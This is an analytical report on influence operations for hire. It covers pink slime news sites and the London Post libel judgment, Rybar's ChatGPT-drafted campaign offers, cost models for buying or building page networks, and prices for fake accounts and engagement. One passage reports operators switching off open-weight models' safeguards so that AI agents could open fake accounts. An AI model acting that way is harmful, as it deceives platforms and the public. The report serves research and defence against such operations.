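Another site, London Daily News, publishes its prices. Kennedy reports that it charges £25 for a press release, £95 a month for an individual to publish up to seven articles a week, and £195 a month for an agency to publish up to twelve. An agency that uses its full allowance pays less than £4 an article. The site calls itself a "self-publishing news platform", and almost none of its articles name an author. Four of the articles promote Octobank, an Uzbek bank whose critics told the European Commission that it was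 helping Russia get around sanctions.

An attack costs more to arrange than an advertisement, and its buyer has more reason to hide. In October 2026 a man who runs a pink slime operation answered emailed questions for *Information wars* (Dinneen, 2026). He called himself "Anonymous watchman of the freedom of speech, retired" and said that he published stories for anyone who paid. He said his customers included "lovely Kazakhs", Ukrainian oligarchs, and French, German or Israeli "crypto gambling crooks". He named no individual customers and mentioned no government, though a seller with a government client would have reason to leave it out. Oligarchs also sometimes do favours for governments, so the seller may not know on whose behalf he is working.

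### What one article did

A libel case provides the best evidence of what such an article can do. On 19 October 2024 the London Post accused Ovik Mkrtchyan, a businessman with projects in Uzbekistan, of leading a corruption network that embezzled state funds. He sued 2Trom and its director, Viktor Tokarev, neither of whom responded. Mr Justice Fordham (2026), in *Mktrchyan v 2Trom Media Group*, awarded him £105,000 in damages. Solicitors Journal's *Mktrchyan v 2Trom Media Group* gives the costs as £117,663.

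Fordham put the article's British readership in the thousands. The site gets about 50,000 visits a month, and a local news audience has little interest in Uzbek banking. Its most important readers were compliance staff at banks. On 27 November, less than six weeks after publication, the online bank Revolut began checking one of Mkrtchyan's companies. It suspended the company's account in January, before its own deadline for answers had passed, and in March said it would close that account and a relative's personal account. Another provider, Emerald24, refused to open an account for his parent company. Fordham found that the article was an effective cause of these refusals.

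Banks screen customers by searching for bad news about them, increasingly with software that can't easily tell a newspaper from a site that looks like one. Steven Buckley of City University told Dinneen that in some countries a couple of articles might be enough to get an account flagged. Dinneen argues that the articles are also meant to influence the AI summaries that search engines show. If so, the buyer of a smear, unlike most buyers of propaganda, needs one search result on one name. A site with few readers can supply it as long as search engines treat the site as a credible source. Kennedy reported in *Photographer awarded compensation from news website whose owners cannot be found* that Google News did.

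The finding about the banks is weaker than it sounds because nobody contested it. Fordham accepted it on the balance of probabilities, based on Mkrtchyan's evidence and the timing. But anonymous Russian-language sites and social media accounts had been attacking Mkrtchyan since August 2024, and he had spent three months of that year in detention in Uzbekistan before the authorities cleared him. A compliance officer could have come across either, and a defendant who had appeared in court would have said so. However, the London Post's version was the first prominent one in English, and a British bank would find it more quickly than a Russian post.

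The judgment also does not identify who ordered the article, and Fordham said he was making no finding about anyone outside the case. He accepted that the article was not journalism and belonged to an apparently coordinated campaign, partly because the site otherwise published hardly any foreign news. Mkrtchyan is unlikely to collect much. A photographer who had sued 2Trom over a stolen picture won £335, but enforcement officers could not find anyone to give the judgment to. The article about Mkrtchyan was still online when Dinneen (2026) reported the award in *Russian propaganda website hit with record 'pink slime' payout*.

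### The London Post and Russia

That headline goes further than the judgment. The case for a Russian connection starts with 2Trom's own website, which lists three main owners: Tokarev, BE Group and Moscow Media Group. A unit of Moscow Media Group has advertised its work for the Russian Presidential Administration, both houses of parliament and ministries. *Tommy Robinson and the London News Website* (Byline Times, 2026) adds that cryptocurrency payments lead to Russian agents who specialise in "black PR", or smears for hire.

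A public relations group that has worked for the Kremlin also has other clients. Russian businesses have long used black PR in disputes, so even a payment from a Russian agent could have come from a rival with a grievance about land or a bank. A former senior figure at 2Trom told Dinneen that Moscow Media Group still held a share but had done little beyond helping to design and launch the sites, and that BE Group had more creative control. Dinneen was told that BE Group is an Israeli media company based in Gibraltar, but Kennedy could find no trace of it online. The source spoke anonymously and may have wanted to play down Russian involvement, but nobody has published a document that contradicts the account.

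Several clients with separate enemies would explain the London Post's choice of targets better than a single client would. The site attacked an exiled Kazakh politician, which would suit Kazakhstan's government, and a Russian dissident who had made his money in property, which would suit Moscow. The article on Mkrtchyan blames "American elites" for exploiting Central Asia, which a Russian propagandist could have written. But its main target was a man whose projects the Uzbek government had repeatedly approved, and Moscow has no known quarrel with him. A business rival who borrowed fashionable anti-American language would explain the article at least as well as a Russian propagandist would.

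Some of the published evidence is also not independent. City AM's investigation relied on Byline Times for the ownership of Moscow Media Group and the cryptocurrency payments. Mkrtchyan's lawyers then put both articles before the court, and the judgment quotes City AM's summary of the Byline Times report as if it came from Byline Times. The two newspapers and the High Court judgment therefore provide only one independent account of the Russian payments. Byline Times did its own reporting on the payments and may be correct, but it relied partly on unnamed sources, and none of the coverage ties a payment to a Russian state body or to the article about Mkrtchyan.

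### Rybar's services

Rybar built a large audience as a Russian military channel on Telegram before it looked for customers. Its main channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The US State Department has said that Rostec, Russia's state-owned defence conglomerate, has funded Rybar.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, at least some of them probably run from Russia. Their users wrote prompts mostly in Russian and asked for posts in Russian, English and Spanish. Some of these posts appeared under Rybar's name. The main user also produced batches of short English comments, which turned up on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to Rybar. OpenAI could not establish how the comments got there. Rybar may secretly own those accounts, or it may supply text to their owners.

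In one batch, the user asked for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most successful had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least successful had 57 views, on an account with 827 followers. The tweets came from the same prompt and had the same purpose, so OpenAI concluded that the number of followers mattered more than the use of AI. Six tweets is a tiny sample, but the result matches what happened to the other campaigns that could produce text easily but had no audience. A customer who hires Rybar would be paying mainly for the followers.

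The same user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could offer to unnamed clients. Rybar would run X and Telegram accounts, set up a bilingual "investigative journalism" site about Africa, place paid articles in French-language media and provide a network of accounts to amplify them. Another prompt was about a proposal for what looked like an election interference team, apparently in Africa, that would recruit local agents, organise large events and work online. The user also discussed an information campaign in the Democratic Republic of Congo, asked how elections work in Burundi and Cameroon, and sketched a campaign in Madagascar that included inflaming street protests. The most ambitious project would have cost up to $600,000 a year.

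OpenAI found no activity on the ground in Africa that matched these plans. The records are strong evidence that somebody at or near Rybar wanted to sell election interference and had worked out a price, but no evidence that anyone bought it. OpenAI saw only the drafting of proposals, and sellers draft many more than they carry out. The intended client could have been an African politician, a Russian company with interests there, or a Russian ministry that Rybar hoped would pay for the team.

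In a second African case in OpenAI's report, an influence operation apparently did buy a Facebook page. A ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, wrote articles praising Russia and attacking Ukraine, Britain and the United States. African news sites published them under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, an invented academic with a supposed doctorate from Bergen. The user passed on a manager's edits in Russian, so the writing was part of a job. One of the Facebook pages that carried the user's posts had been called "Farmtown5" before it became "Kenya Watchtower", which OpenAI took as a sign that the operation had acquired it from an unrelated supplier. This is the closest example so far to a documented purchase of the kind that the Vietnamese and Sri Lankan networks would make possible. The purchase is still inferred from the name change, since neither a seller nor a payment has been identified, and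 OpenAI did not say that a Russian state body was behind the operation.

### Why the client is hard to find

The service that ran on Claude rented out personas that talked to people, and STOIC sold personas along with articles and websites. The London sites sell a place to publish, and Rybar offered a complete campaign, including local agents. The more complete the service, the fewer traces the client leaves. Someone who buys an article has to supply a story, and its subject may reveal who the client is. The buyer of a whole campaign can leave the writing, the accounts and the local agents to the firm, so that only the payment connects the client to the campaign.

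Sellers also hide their own identities, which protects the buyers too. The London Post's web address is registered to a company that conceals the identities of website owners. According to Dinneen's source, 2Trom is no longer the real holding company, and the owners have put each title into a separate shell company with an unrelated name. Dinneen visited the registered addresses and met residents who had never heard of the directors.

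Campaigns may also subcontract some of their work. OpenAI's February report describes a campaign in defence of Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian under arrest in Argentina whom prosecutors there regard as a cult leader. Users who mostly wrote in Russian produced articles and comments in Argentinian Spanish. The campaign ran six Facebook pages that posed as Argentinian news outlets, all created within two days in October 2025, and managed some of them from Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. Part of the work went to an operator for hire in Pakistan, whose instructions called for 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress reports.

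OpenAI did not identify who paid the Russian speakers running false news outlets in Latin America, but the subject makes Rudnev's supporters a much more likely client than the Kremlin. From outside, the operation looks exactly like one run by the Kremlin, and if the same people had posted about Ukraine, almost everyone would have named Moscow. The Pakistani operator presumably has other customers, as anyone who makes a living this way would. If one of them were a government, and the operator reused a few accounts, an investigator would find a real technical link between that government's campaign and Rudnev's.

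Investigators usually connect campaigns by what they share, such as a server, an advertising account or a ChatGPT login. When one organisation does all its own work, these links lead to whoever is responsible. The main trouble with firms that have many clients is that the links lead only to the firm. Google may have run into this problem when it suspected a single customer behind the Chinese public relations firms it grouped as GLASSBRIDGE. The opposite error is also possible, because people who know that a firm has worked for one government tend to credit that government with everything the firm does, as some of the coverage of the London Post shows.

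The quality of the work is also becoming a less useful clue to who is behind an operation. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) warns that its investigators can no longer rely on sophistication as a sign, because AI has improved every stage of an attack for every kind of attacker. The warning mainly concerns hacking, but the persona service suggests that it also applies to influence work. Before 2023, a hundred consistent characters arguing in several languages would have required a staff that few private firms could afford, so investigators would have been right to suspect a state.

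The Times could name a client for STOIC because officials in the client's government talked and documents leaked. OpenAI and Meta had the firm's prompts, logins and accounts but could not identify the client from them. Vendors do sometimes reveal what a client has asked for, as the operator in Pakistan did when he pasted his client's instructions into ChatGPT for help carrying them out.

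## What the cases share and what buying saves a state

The six cases range from networks with no known client to a consultancy that took instructions from Kremlin officials. The table compares what each operator had before a state client appeared, how the two began working together, and how strong the evidence is.

| Case | What existed before the state client | Who approached whom | Relation to a state | Grade of evidence | AI's role |
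|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad-funded networks on Facebook and YouTube | Pages, channels and websites with millions of followers | No approach found | None shown | Technical traces and content; the Sri Lankan operator also described his method | Makes most of the text, pictures and voices |
| AdNow | An advertising network whose founder had worked for United Russia | Unknown | None shown in Romania, though "tolerated" is plausible | Tax records for payments to the sites; technical traces and career histories for the Russian side | Fake endorsements by doctors; articles on many of the funded sites |
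| Doppelganger | A consultancy with Russian state clients; hosting and traffic firms with criminal customers | Kremlin officials instructed the consultancy; the campaign rented the rest | Consultancy hired; none shown for most suppliers | Court affidavit and leaked files; technical traces for the suppliers | Edited articles and comments, later made images and deepfakes |
| Dougan and Storm-1516 | One man's skill with websites | First contact unclear; he was working with the Moscow Center by March 2021 | Hired by the Center | Leaked files that match an intelligence service's documents; official statements on the GRU | Rewrote thousands of articles, from 2024 on his own server |
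| Chinese companies | A state institute's monitoring software; fake local news sites that sold advertising | Companies advertised and public offices bought | Changchun hired Baitao; GoLaxy probably hired | A published contract for Baitao; leaked papers for GoLaxy | Profiling and translation; by GoLaxy's account, also replies from invented personas |
| Firms with several clients | Persona services, a marketing agency, news sites for rent, a large Telegram channel | Rybar drafted offers; otherwise unknown | Israeli ministry reportedly hired STOIC, which the ministry denies; none shown for most others | AI companies' records for the operators; officials and documents for the ministry | From nearly everything (the service run on Claude) to very little (the London Post) |

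### How states found their suppliers

Most of the documented payments went to people who were already selling political or publicity work. The Social Design Agency had earned its income from Russian politics for twenty years, STOIC was a political marketing firm, and Baitao was a publicity agency. Businesses that depend on clicks, such as the Vietnamese pages, have no proven state client. Nobody has documented a state taking over a clickbait network and using it for propaganda, which would be the clearest case of conversion. The closest example is a single Facebook page, Farmtown5, which became Kenya Watchtower and carried articles praising Russia.

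Such takeovers may be rare, or they may leave few traces. An agency has invoices, staff who quarrel about pay, and a client who wants written reports, and any of these can lead to a leak. Selling a page takes only a chat and a cryptocurrency transfer. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), written for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga, describes ten cryptocurrency payments to sellers of fake likes and comments. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit could reliably trace only four of them to the seller, even with the buyer's help.

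The evidence also comes disproportionately from operators who rented their AI. Most of what outsiders know about Rybar's offers and the persona service comes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's records. Operators who run open-weight models on their own hardware leave no such records, so the known cases probably overrepresent careless operators.

Sellers often made the first move, so a state with money to spend on influence doesn't have to look for a business to capture. Valery Korovin, who runs the Center that hired Dougan, proposed an internet war to the Russian defence ministry in 2019. Haimai put "Political Propaganda" packages on its price list, and Rybar's user had ChatGPT translate a list of services for future clients.

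This probably explains why none of the six cases clearly counts as co-opted. Dougan comes closest, since he depended on his handlers for a Russian passport. The remains of Prigozhin's network might be a better example, but the handover is undocumented.

In several of the cases, the operator had a client before it used AI. Kremlin officials were directing the Social Design Agency months before ChatGPT existed, and Dougan received his first known payment more than a year before his site began to use a language model. AI let these operators deliver more to their existing clients. At DC Weekly, output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The persona service that ran on Claude is the main exception, since it depended on a language model.

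### The lowest price an owner would accept

A state that wants its own network of Facebook pages has to open accounts, keep them active for months until they look normal, win followers, and replace whatever the platform removes. The cost of building is roughly:

**B = (N ÷ s) × (a + u × t + g)**

N is the number of pages the state wants at the end and s is the share that survive, so it has to start N ÷ s pages. For each page, a is the price of an account, u the monthly cost of posting, t the number of months the page has to age, and g the cost of winning its followers. If half the pages disappear along the way, the total cost doubles.

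An owner who runs such a network for advertising money has already borne these costs. He can't get the money back by refusing a client, so it doesn't affect the least he would accept. He has to consider only what he stands to lose from now on:

**P = G + q × V + R**

P is the lowest price the owner will accept for carrying a campaign. G is the income he gives up while his pages carry the client's posts. q is the added chance that the platform removes his network because of those posts, and V is what the network is worth to him. R is a premium for the remaining risks, such as arrest, sanctions or a client who doesn't pay. Buying makes sense for the state when P is lower than B, and the agreed price will lie between the two. If many owners compete for the work, the price will be close to P.

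The income the owner gives up, G, depends on the message. Facebook users don't click on praise for an embassy, so an owner who posts it loses most of his income for as long as the campaign lasts. The Sri Lankan network already made its money from hostility to migrants, so its owner would lose no clicks by posting more of it for a client, and G would be close to zero. A state that wants to stir up quarrels can therefore pay less than one that wants to be liked. This may partly explain why Russia's campaigns seem to fit easily among ordinary clickbait and China's do not.

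The premium, R, depends on what the owner knows. An owner who thinks he is working for a marketing agency will not charge for the risk of American sanctions, so intermediaries lower the price as well as hide the client. Fazze's offers to European bloggers worked this way, since a blogger who hears from an agency prices the job as advertising.

### An illustrative price for 340 pages

This example uses real figures where they exist and guesses where they don't, so it shows how the formula works and is not an estimate of any actual deal.

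Facebook paid creators an average of about $185 per account in 2025. At that rate, the 340 pages run largely from Vietnam would earn about $63,000 a year. If a client wants all of them for a year and the client's posts earn nothing, G is the full $63,000.

The only convenient figure for q, the chance of removal, comes from Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, who found that within five weeks Facebook had removed 39% of the fake accounts they identified. Those accounts sold likes and comments. Pages with real followers probably last longer, so 39% is likely too high. If the owner would need a year to rebuild, the network is worth one year's income to him, and the expected loss is 0.39 × $63,000, or about $24,600. If the premium for risk, which nobody has measured, is half the sum of the other two terms, it comes to $43,800, and the lowest price is about $131,000.

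That is less than a quarter of the $600,000 a year that Rybar's most ambitious African project would have cost, and about a fifteenth of what Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs reportedly allocated to STOIC's campaign.

The $185 is the weakest number in the example, because Facebook pays for popularity, which is very uneven. A single rumour can bring one page tens of millions of views, while a typical page in the Vietnamese network has 11,000 followers. A handful of the 340 pages probably earn most of the money, and a sensible buyer would ask for only those.

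The Vietnamese owners also earn most of their money from advertisements on their own websites. Meta's figures leave out that income, so the real total is probably higher than $63,000, perhaps much higher. The other two terms depend on income in this example, so the price rises in proportion. A network that earned ten times as much would cost about $1.3 million for the year, still less than STOIC's budget.

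If a client's posts made up only one in twenty for three months, the lost income, G, would fall to about $800. The expected loss would still be $24,600 if this smaller campaign were just as likely to get the network removed, so nearly the whole price would be payment for risk.

Building looks far more expensive than buying at first. Mirko Ceselkoski, the marketing teacher in Veles, told his students to spend up to $10 a day on test advertisements for a new page. At that maximum, six months of advertisements would cost $1,800 a page, or $612,000 for 340 pages. If Facebook removed 39% of the pages along the way, ending up with 340 would cost about $1 million, nearly eight times the price of buying them.

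These figures aren't comparable, because no owner would spend $1 million on a network that earns $63,000 a year. Either the network earns far more than the average or, more likely, its owners built it for far less than Ceselkoski's budget, since he was aiming for half a million followers and the typical Vietnamese page has 11,000. A state could use the same cheap methods, so buying a network may save it much less money than the comparison suggests.

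The saving in time is more certain, since a client who needs a campaign within weeks can't wait six months for pages to age.

### Accounts and engagement are cheap

Platforms usually ask new users to enter a code from a text message, and vendors with racks of SIM cards sell these codes to people who want fake accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko et al., 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of a code for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. In the year to July 2025, a code cost a worldwide average of $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

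Prices also vary by country, from $0.08 in Russia and $0.26 in the United States to $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID. The high price does little to protect Japanese people on Facebook, because an account registered in Russia can post about any country. WhatsApp and Telegram show where a phone number comes from, so a campaign needs local numbers. In the month before 61 national elections, the price of WhatsApp codes rose by 15% on average and that of Telegram codes by 12%. The researchers found no such rise for Facebook or Instagram.

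Buyers may pay more than the listed price because some verification attempts fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large provider and more than 90% with another. Without refunds, a buyer using the first provider would pay nearly five times the listed price per verified account, which would still be very little.

Finished accounts cost about as much as the codes. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found an average price of 8.6 euro cents for a Facebook account and less than one cent for an Instagram account. At these prices, removals add almost nothing to the buyer's costs. Over five weeks, Facebook removed 39% of the fake accounts, X removed 82% and TikTok removed 4%. If Facebook kept removing accounts at that rate, someone who wanted 100 Facebook accounts after six months would have to start with about 1,300, which would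 cost about €110.

Likes, comments and views are also cheap. In their advertising test, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought ready-to-use advertising accounts from dealers and promoted AI-generated posts on five platforms. They paid €130 for 206,234 views and another €121 for 17,442 fake comments, less than a cent each. On Instagram the sellers delivered more than three times as many comments as the researchers had ordered, presumably because the extra ones cost them nothing. (The researchers give the same total, about €252, for a separate test on ordinary posts, which may be a mistake.)

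A state can buy views instead of a network. At €130 for 206,234 views, the 45 million views that the Sri Lankan network's ten most popular posts received would cost about €28,000. A state that only wants people to see a message can advertise, as Doppelganger did on Facebook.

Propaganda may cost more, however. The study used only non-political material, and platforms check political advertisements more closely. People also showed little interest, with about one like per thousand views. A page's own followers are more likely to comment and share, which spreads the post for free.

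Accounts cost a few cents and views far less than a cent, so the only valuable part of a ready-made network is its real followers. Cheap fake engagement makes these hard to recognise. Ten euros buys 156,000 views on X, so any seller can make a page with no real audience look popular. InfinitUs bought fake likes for its news outlet, and a foreign ministry that judged the outlet by its numbers would have overpaid. Buyers who can't tell which pages have real followers will offer a price between the value of a good page and a bad one, and owners of good pages will then prefer to keep their advertising income. This could be one reason why documented purchases are so rare.

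### Operations that built their own fronts

Several campaigns exposed in 2026 did not use a ready-made network. In August OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described the International Burke Institute, the research institute with borrowed experts. The institute calls itself an "expert community" and gives an address in Israel. Its website, registered in February 2025, listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts by July 2026.

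Building the institute cannot have cost much, since 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI checked that were attributed to its experts were copies of work published elsewhere. The site credited one of them, a Migration Policy Institute article, to an Australian professor of food science. ChatGPT did not write the articles, but users who were very likely in Russia asked it for comments and posts promoting the site and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian. The site still called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light.

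Most of the posts got few views, and OpenAI placed the campaign low in the third of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads. But Telegram channels linked to the operators generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, about as many as a typical page in the Vietnamese network. Some of these followers may be fake, since Telegram followers can be bought. If most are real, the operators built for themselves the kind of audience a buyer would get from the Vietnamese network, though with about a dozen channels rather than hundreds of pages.

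OpenAI did not say who employed the users. It also found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences, but could not tell how they were connected with the users in Russia. The institute issued an unsigned statement disputing press coverage of OpenAI's findings. The statement did not address UNICEF's denial that it was a partner, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

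The Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October took more effort. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes the operation's Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The operators hired local people who did real research and apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Paying staff costs more than copying articles, but the result is much harder to expose because most of what the center published was genuine. The operators made some fakes with ChatGPT, including supposedly leaked documents, but used it mostly to write reports to their superiors.

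The operators got their widest reach from a trick that required no existing audience. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that they said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported on one such event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera. OpenAI found that the operators had also taken credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their reports need some caution, but the press coverage and the politician's response were real.

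The Iranian operators relied on the existing audiences of the outlets that published them. They invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to improve the articles published under those names and pitch them to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. The operators' own social media comments drew little attention. An editor who accepts an article provides readers and credibility for free, so this method costs less than even the cheapest network.

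Borrowing has limits that a buyer would avoid. About six or seven articles appeared each month between July 2025 and October 2026, and some of them were republications. The writer has to satisfy editors, who can also undo the work later. The Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by the invented authors, then took down the authors' pages. An outlet that readily accepts criticism of American policy probably has many readers who already agree with it. A state that wants to reach several million Canadians within a day would still do better with a network.

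Governments also probably did not build these fronts with their own staff. OpenAI saw signs that the Russian operation was connected with Politology, an organisation that reportedly succeeded Prigozhin's influence business, and said the Iranian activity looked like a commercial actor's campaign for hire. In both cases the state may have paid a contractor, which then created the front. These campaigns are evidence that states don't need to buy an audience, but not that they avoid hiring firms.

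State employees use AI directly for some of the writing. DiResta mentions Iranian state propagandists who used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, who used it to churn out articles. Anton Dek, who helped create the Cambridge index, says state actors are hard to see in the market for fake accounts because they often rely on their own closed systems. He suspects they still outsource some work to smaller sellers.

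### Agents that open their own accounts

AI agents, programs that can operate other software and complete tasks on their own, may lower the cost of building much further. In the New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) report that hundreds of agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics. The operators had built the agents on Chinese open-weight models. American officials said that in most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from creating a fake account.

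In the formula for building, agents cut the price of an account (a) and the monthly cost of posting on it (u) to almost nothing. An agent can post harmless pictures for six months without a salary, and if the platform removes the account, a replacement can start the next day. Sellers of aged fake accounts, and services that rent out personas as the one on Claude did, would then have little to offer.

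Text was already cheap to produce. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) had four small models that could run on ordinary hardware reply to 180 Reddit discussions in the voices of eight political characters. Another small model judged the 11,520 replies. The description of the character affected the results more than the choice of model, so an operator doesn't need the best model. The replies became more extreme when the models had to answer a counter-argument. Olejnik did not measure whether people would find the replies persuasive. The only judge was a model, and one of the four models it judged was a version of it.

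Platforms' defences may raise the price again. When Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues wrote a program to open accounts automatically in the autumn of 2025, Facebook suspended the accounts immediately. X and Instagram required a CAPTCHA, which a paid service could solve, and TikTok and YouTube did little to stop the program. The agents the Times describes got onto Facebook less than a year later. They may have been better at imitating people than the researchers' program, but the Times does not report how many of their attempts failed.

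One company's experience suggests that bought accounts often fail. IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group, used agents running on DeepSeek's model to operate fake accounts that posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before the Israeli elections. Even with these agents, the company still bought its accounts from a dealer. Co-founder Maor Sellek said it had bought 10,000 and that only about 1,000 worked, according to The Jerusalem Post. At the average Facebook price, 10,000 accounts would cost €860, or about €0.86 for each one that worked.

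Sellek describes the project as defensive research and denies that IntelEye runs influence campaigns. He also said the agents' comments were not very successful at getting people to respond. He had an interest in playing down their effect, but the Times also called the agents' campaigns "crude," which is consistent with his account.

Agents threaten some sellers more than others. They can replace invented people, but they can't quickly produce 11,000 real Canadians who chose to follow a page. If buyers are paying for real followers, ad-funded networks should keep most of their value for now, and firms that rent out personas should lose theirs first. This could change if agents learn to win followers by talking to people, which the evidence doesn't rule out. Owners of clickbait pages can also use agents, which would give them more pages to sell.

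A campaign that loses its AI supplier can also find another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked an influence operation Anthropic had exposed that year to the people behind "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had shut down in 2024. Losing access to OpenAI's models had apparently not stopped them.

### What the campaigns achieve

The prices above are for accounts, posts or views, but a state presumably wants to change what people think or do, and nobody knows what that costs. In October 2026 DiResta accepted that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but questioned their effect on public opinion.

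Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) quotes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, as saying after the leak of the GoLaxy papers that campaigns could now develop and deliver content with an efficiency, speed and scale "we've never seen before". Nakasone now directs an institute at Vanderbilt, the university that published the papers. His remark is about output, so it is compatible with DiResta's doubts. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, told KQED in 2024 that AI helps with volume and translation but not with the main problem of putting content in front of people in a way that seems credible.

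The best argument for buying a network is that its pages already have followers, which solves part of the problem of reaching people. The October cases support this indirectly. OpenAI compared the campaigns and found that false stories in established outlets appeared to reach more people than fake social media accounts did. But the Breakout Scale that OpenAI uses also measures reach. OpenAI rated the Russian operation so highly largely because one politician responded in public to the story about Peru. That politician is on the Polish far right and very likely disliked Bandera already, so the response is weak evidence that the story changed anyone's views.

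The DC Weekly experiment found that the site's articles persuaded people, but the participants were paid to read them. Nobody has run a comparable test on followers of a clickbait page, who see a post while scrolling through recipes and celebrity death notices. A researcher could do this cheaply by showing people the same false claim on a page they already follow and on an unfamiliar one.

Sellers have no reason to test whether their campaigns work, because they do better when a client counts views. Fear among the targets also helps their business. Thomas Rid of Johns Hopkins University, speaking on Lawfare's podcast, partly attributed the number of countries and contractors in this field to a collective fear of influence operations, and described it as a feedback loop. The Social Design Agency, for example, used Western reports about its campaign to advertise its work. A state can therefore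 keep buying for years without learning whether the campaigns work, and its repeat orders are not evidence that they do.

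## Where the path from business to state campaign can be cut

A chokepoint is a service that an operation needs, that few suppliers provide, and that is hard to replace. Advertising companies, platforms, hosts, AI companies and governments have all tried to cut off influence operations and the businesses behind them, but most of the operators carried on. Three tests help to explain why: whether the service has few suppliers, whether replacing it takes a long time or a lot of money, and whether the measure takes effect by the time the business becomes a state campaign. After that, a measure can only make the campaign more expensive.

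### What worked against spam

The tests of supply and replacement come from research on email spam. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues studied which companies a spammer needs between sending an email and getting paid. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam messages over three months in 2010, visited the sites, and placed more than 100 orders for medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. In one case, a network of hijacked computers sent an advertisement for Viagra that linked to a site with a Russian domain. The site's name server was in China and its web server in Brazil. A page on a Turkish server took the card details, a bank in Baku collected the money, and ten days later pills arrived from Chennai.

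Several of these services were concentrated among a few providers. A single Russian registrar had sold almost 40% of the advertised domains. But a spammer who lost a domain could buy another for less than a dollar, and could rent a server from an owner who ignored complaints for as little as $30 a month. Banks were much harder to replace. Few would knowingly process such sales, a new merchant account took days or weeks to open, and three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the goods.

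*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) tested whether closing those accounts worked. By then, brand owners could report a seller to Visa or MasterCard, which pressed the seller's bank to drop him. The researchers compared 48 merchant accounts that had drawn complaints with 185 that had not, after each account went out of use. After a complaint, the seller's next payment went through a different bank in 69% of cases, and in 21% the researchers could no longer buy anything. Without a complaint, the figures were 45% and 18%. Complaints mostly made sellers switch banks rather than close, though switching could cost a seller more than $1 million in revenue that the old bank had held back.

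Counterfeit software was the exception. The complaints covered every sales programme and continued when a programme changed banks, until users of Russian-language forums wrote that all the programmes had closed. At least two survived by dropping the complaining company's products, because only a brand's owner could complain. Online pharmacies adapted better. Most began to disguise their sales as cosmetics or groceries, and some asked customers for identity documents to keep out undercover buyers. These measures also reduced sales, and one advertiser wrote that only about 10% of his orders now went through.

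Advertising income is a possible chokepoint before a content business converts to state work, but a poor one afterwards, because the state can pay by bank transfer or cryptocurrency. A spammer, by contrast, needs card payments for as long as he is in business. Bernhard and colleagues traced a Doppelganger link through its servers, much as the spam researchers traced an order, and they also found a narrow point, the four addresses that belonged to one customer. But the link led to an article that sold nothing, so there was no bank to complain to.

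### Advertising and platform payments

In 2022 Google, Microsoft and others signed the EU's strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation, a voluntary agreement that includes a promise to stop funding disinformation through advertising. *Before & After* (Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared advertising companies' relationships with 461 websites in December 2021 and January 2024. Fact-checkers and academics had rated these websites as sources of misinformation. Websites publish a file that lists the companies allowed to sell their advertising space, and the companies publish lists of the sellers they have approved. Either side may lie, so the researchers counted a relationship only if it appeared in both files.

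Google had stopped working with 51% of its sites and Amazon with 37%, while six of the nine largest networks had dropped 5.4% at most. Google had left 96% of the least visited fifth of its sites but almost none of the most visited. When the team opened the sites in an automated browser, they found ads on 392 of them. Google had served ads on 69% of these and MGID on 7%. The researchers had no comparison group of reliable sites and did not try to prove that the code caused the changes.

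Dropping small sites has some use, because a site with no income may never grow large. But a political buyer would want the popular sites, whose owners kept their contracts.

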